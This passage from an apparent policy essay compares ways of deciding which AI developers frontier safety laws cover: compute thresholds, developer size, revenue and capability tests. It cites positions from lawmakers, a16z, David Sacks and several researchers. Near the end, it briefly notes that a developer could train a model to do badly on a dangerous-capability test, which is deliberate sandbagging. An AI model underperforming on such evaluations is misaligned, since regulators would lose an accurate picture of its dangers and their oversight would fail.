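A chemical plant that stays below a threshold by storing less chlorine has less to release, but an AI developer that stays below one by using better methods to cut its training compute may end up with an equally dangerous model.

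### Who supports each approach, and what they dispute

Lawmakers disagree more about which companies should have duties than about what those duties should be. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law.

Supporters of size-based relief include California's legislature and technology investors. The venture capital firm a16z argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state laws raise costs even for small developers with no ties to those states. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticised a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas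 could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but expected its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as compute gets cheaper. But he assumes that the law should cover only the most advanced models at any given time, rather than every model with a particular dangerous ability.

Bommasani and colleagues argue for considering more than a developer's size. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could count as small by headcount, and they find tests of risk and measures of real-world impact more promising than compute alone. King would combine these approaches, so that the law covered a model that used enough compute or scored high on an official benchmark for dangerous abilities, while the developer's size still determined how much scrutiny it faced.

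Compute and capability tests both regulate at the level of the model, an approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan call "decidedly suboptimal" in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They propose regulating whole companies instead, but this could miss a small team that had built a dangerous model cheaply.

Hazard-based coverage also depends on tests that regulators can trust. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which risk evaluations are reliable enough. A revenue threshold avoids that problem but cannot identify a dangerous model. A hazard-based rule would also fail to identify one if the capability test missed the danger or the developer trained the model to do badly on it. The case for covering small developers is therefore weakest where nobody yet knows what to test for, and strongest for dangers that cheap, reliable tests can detect.
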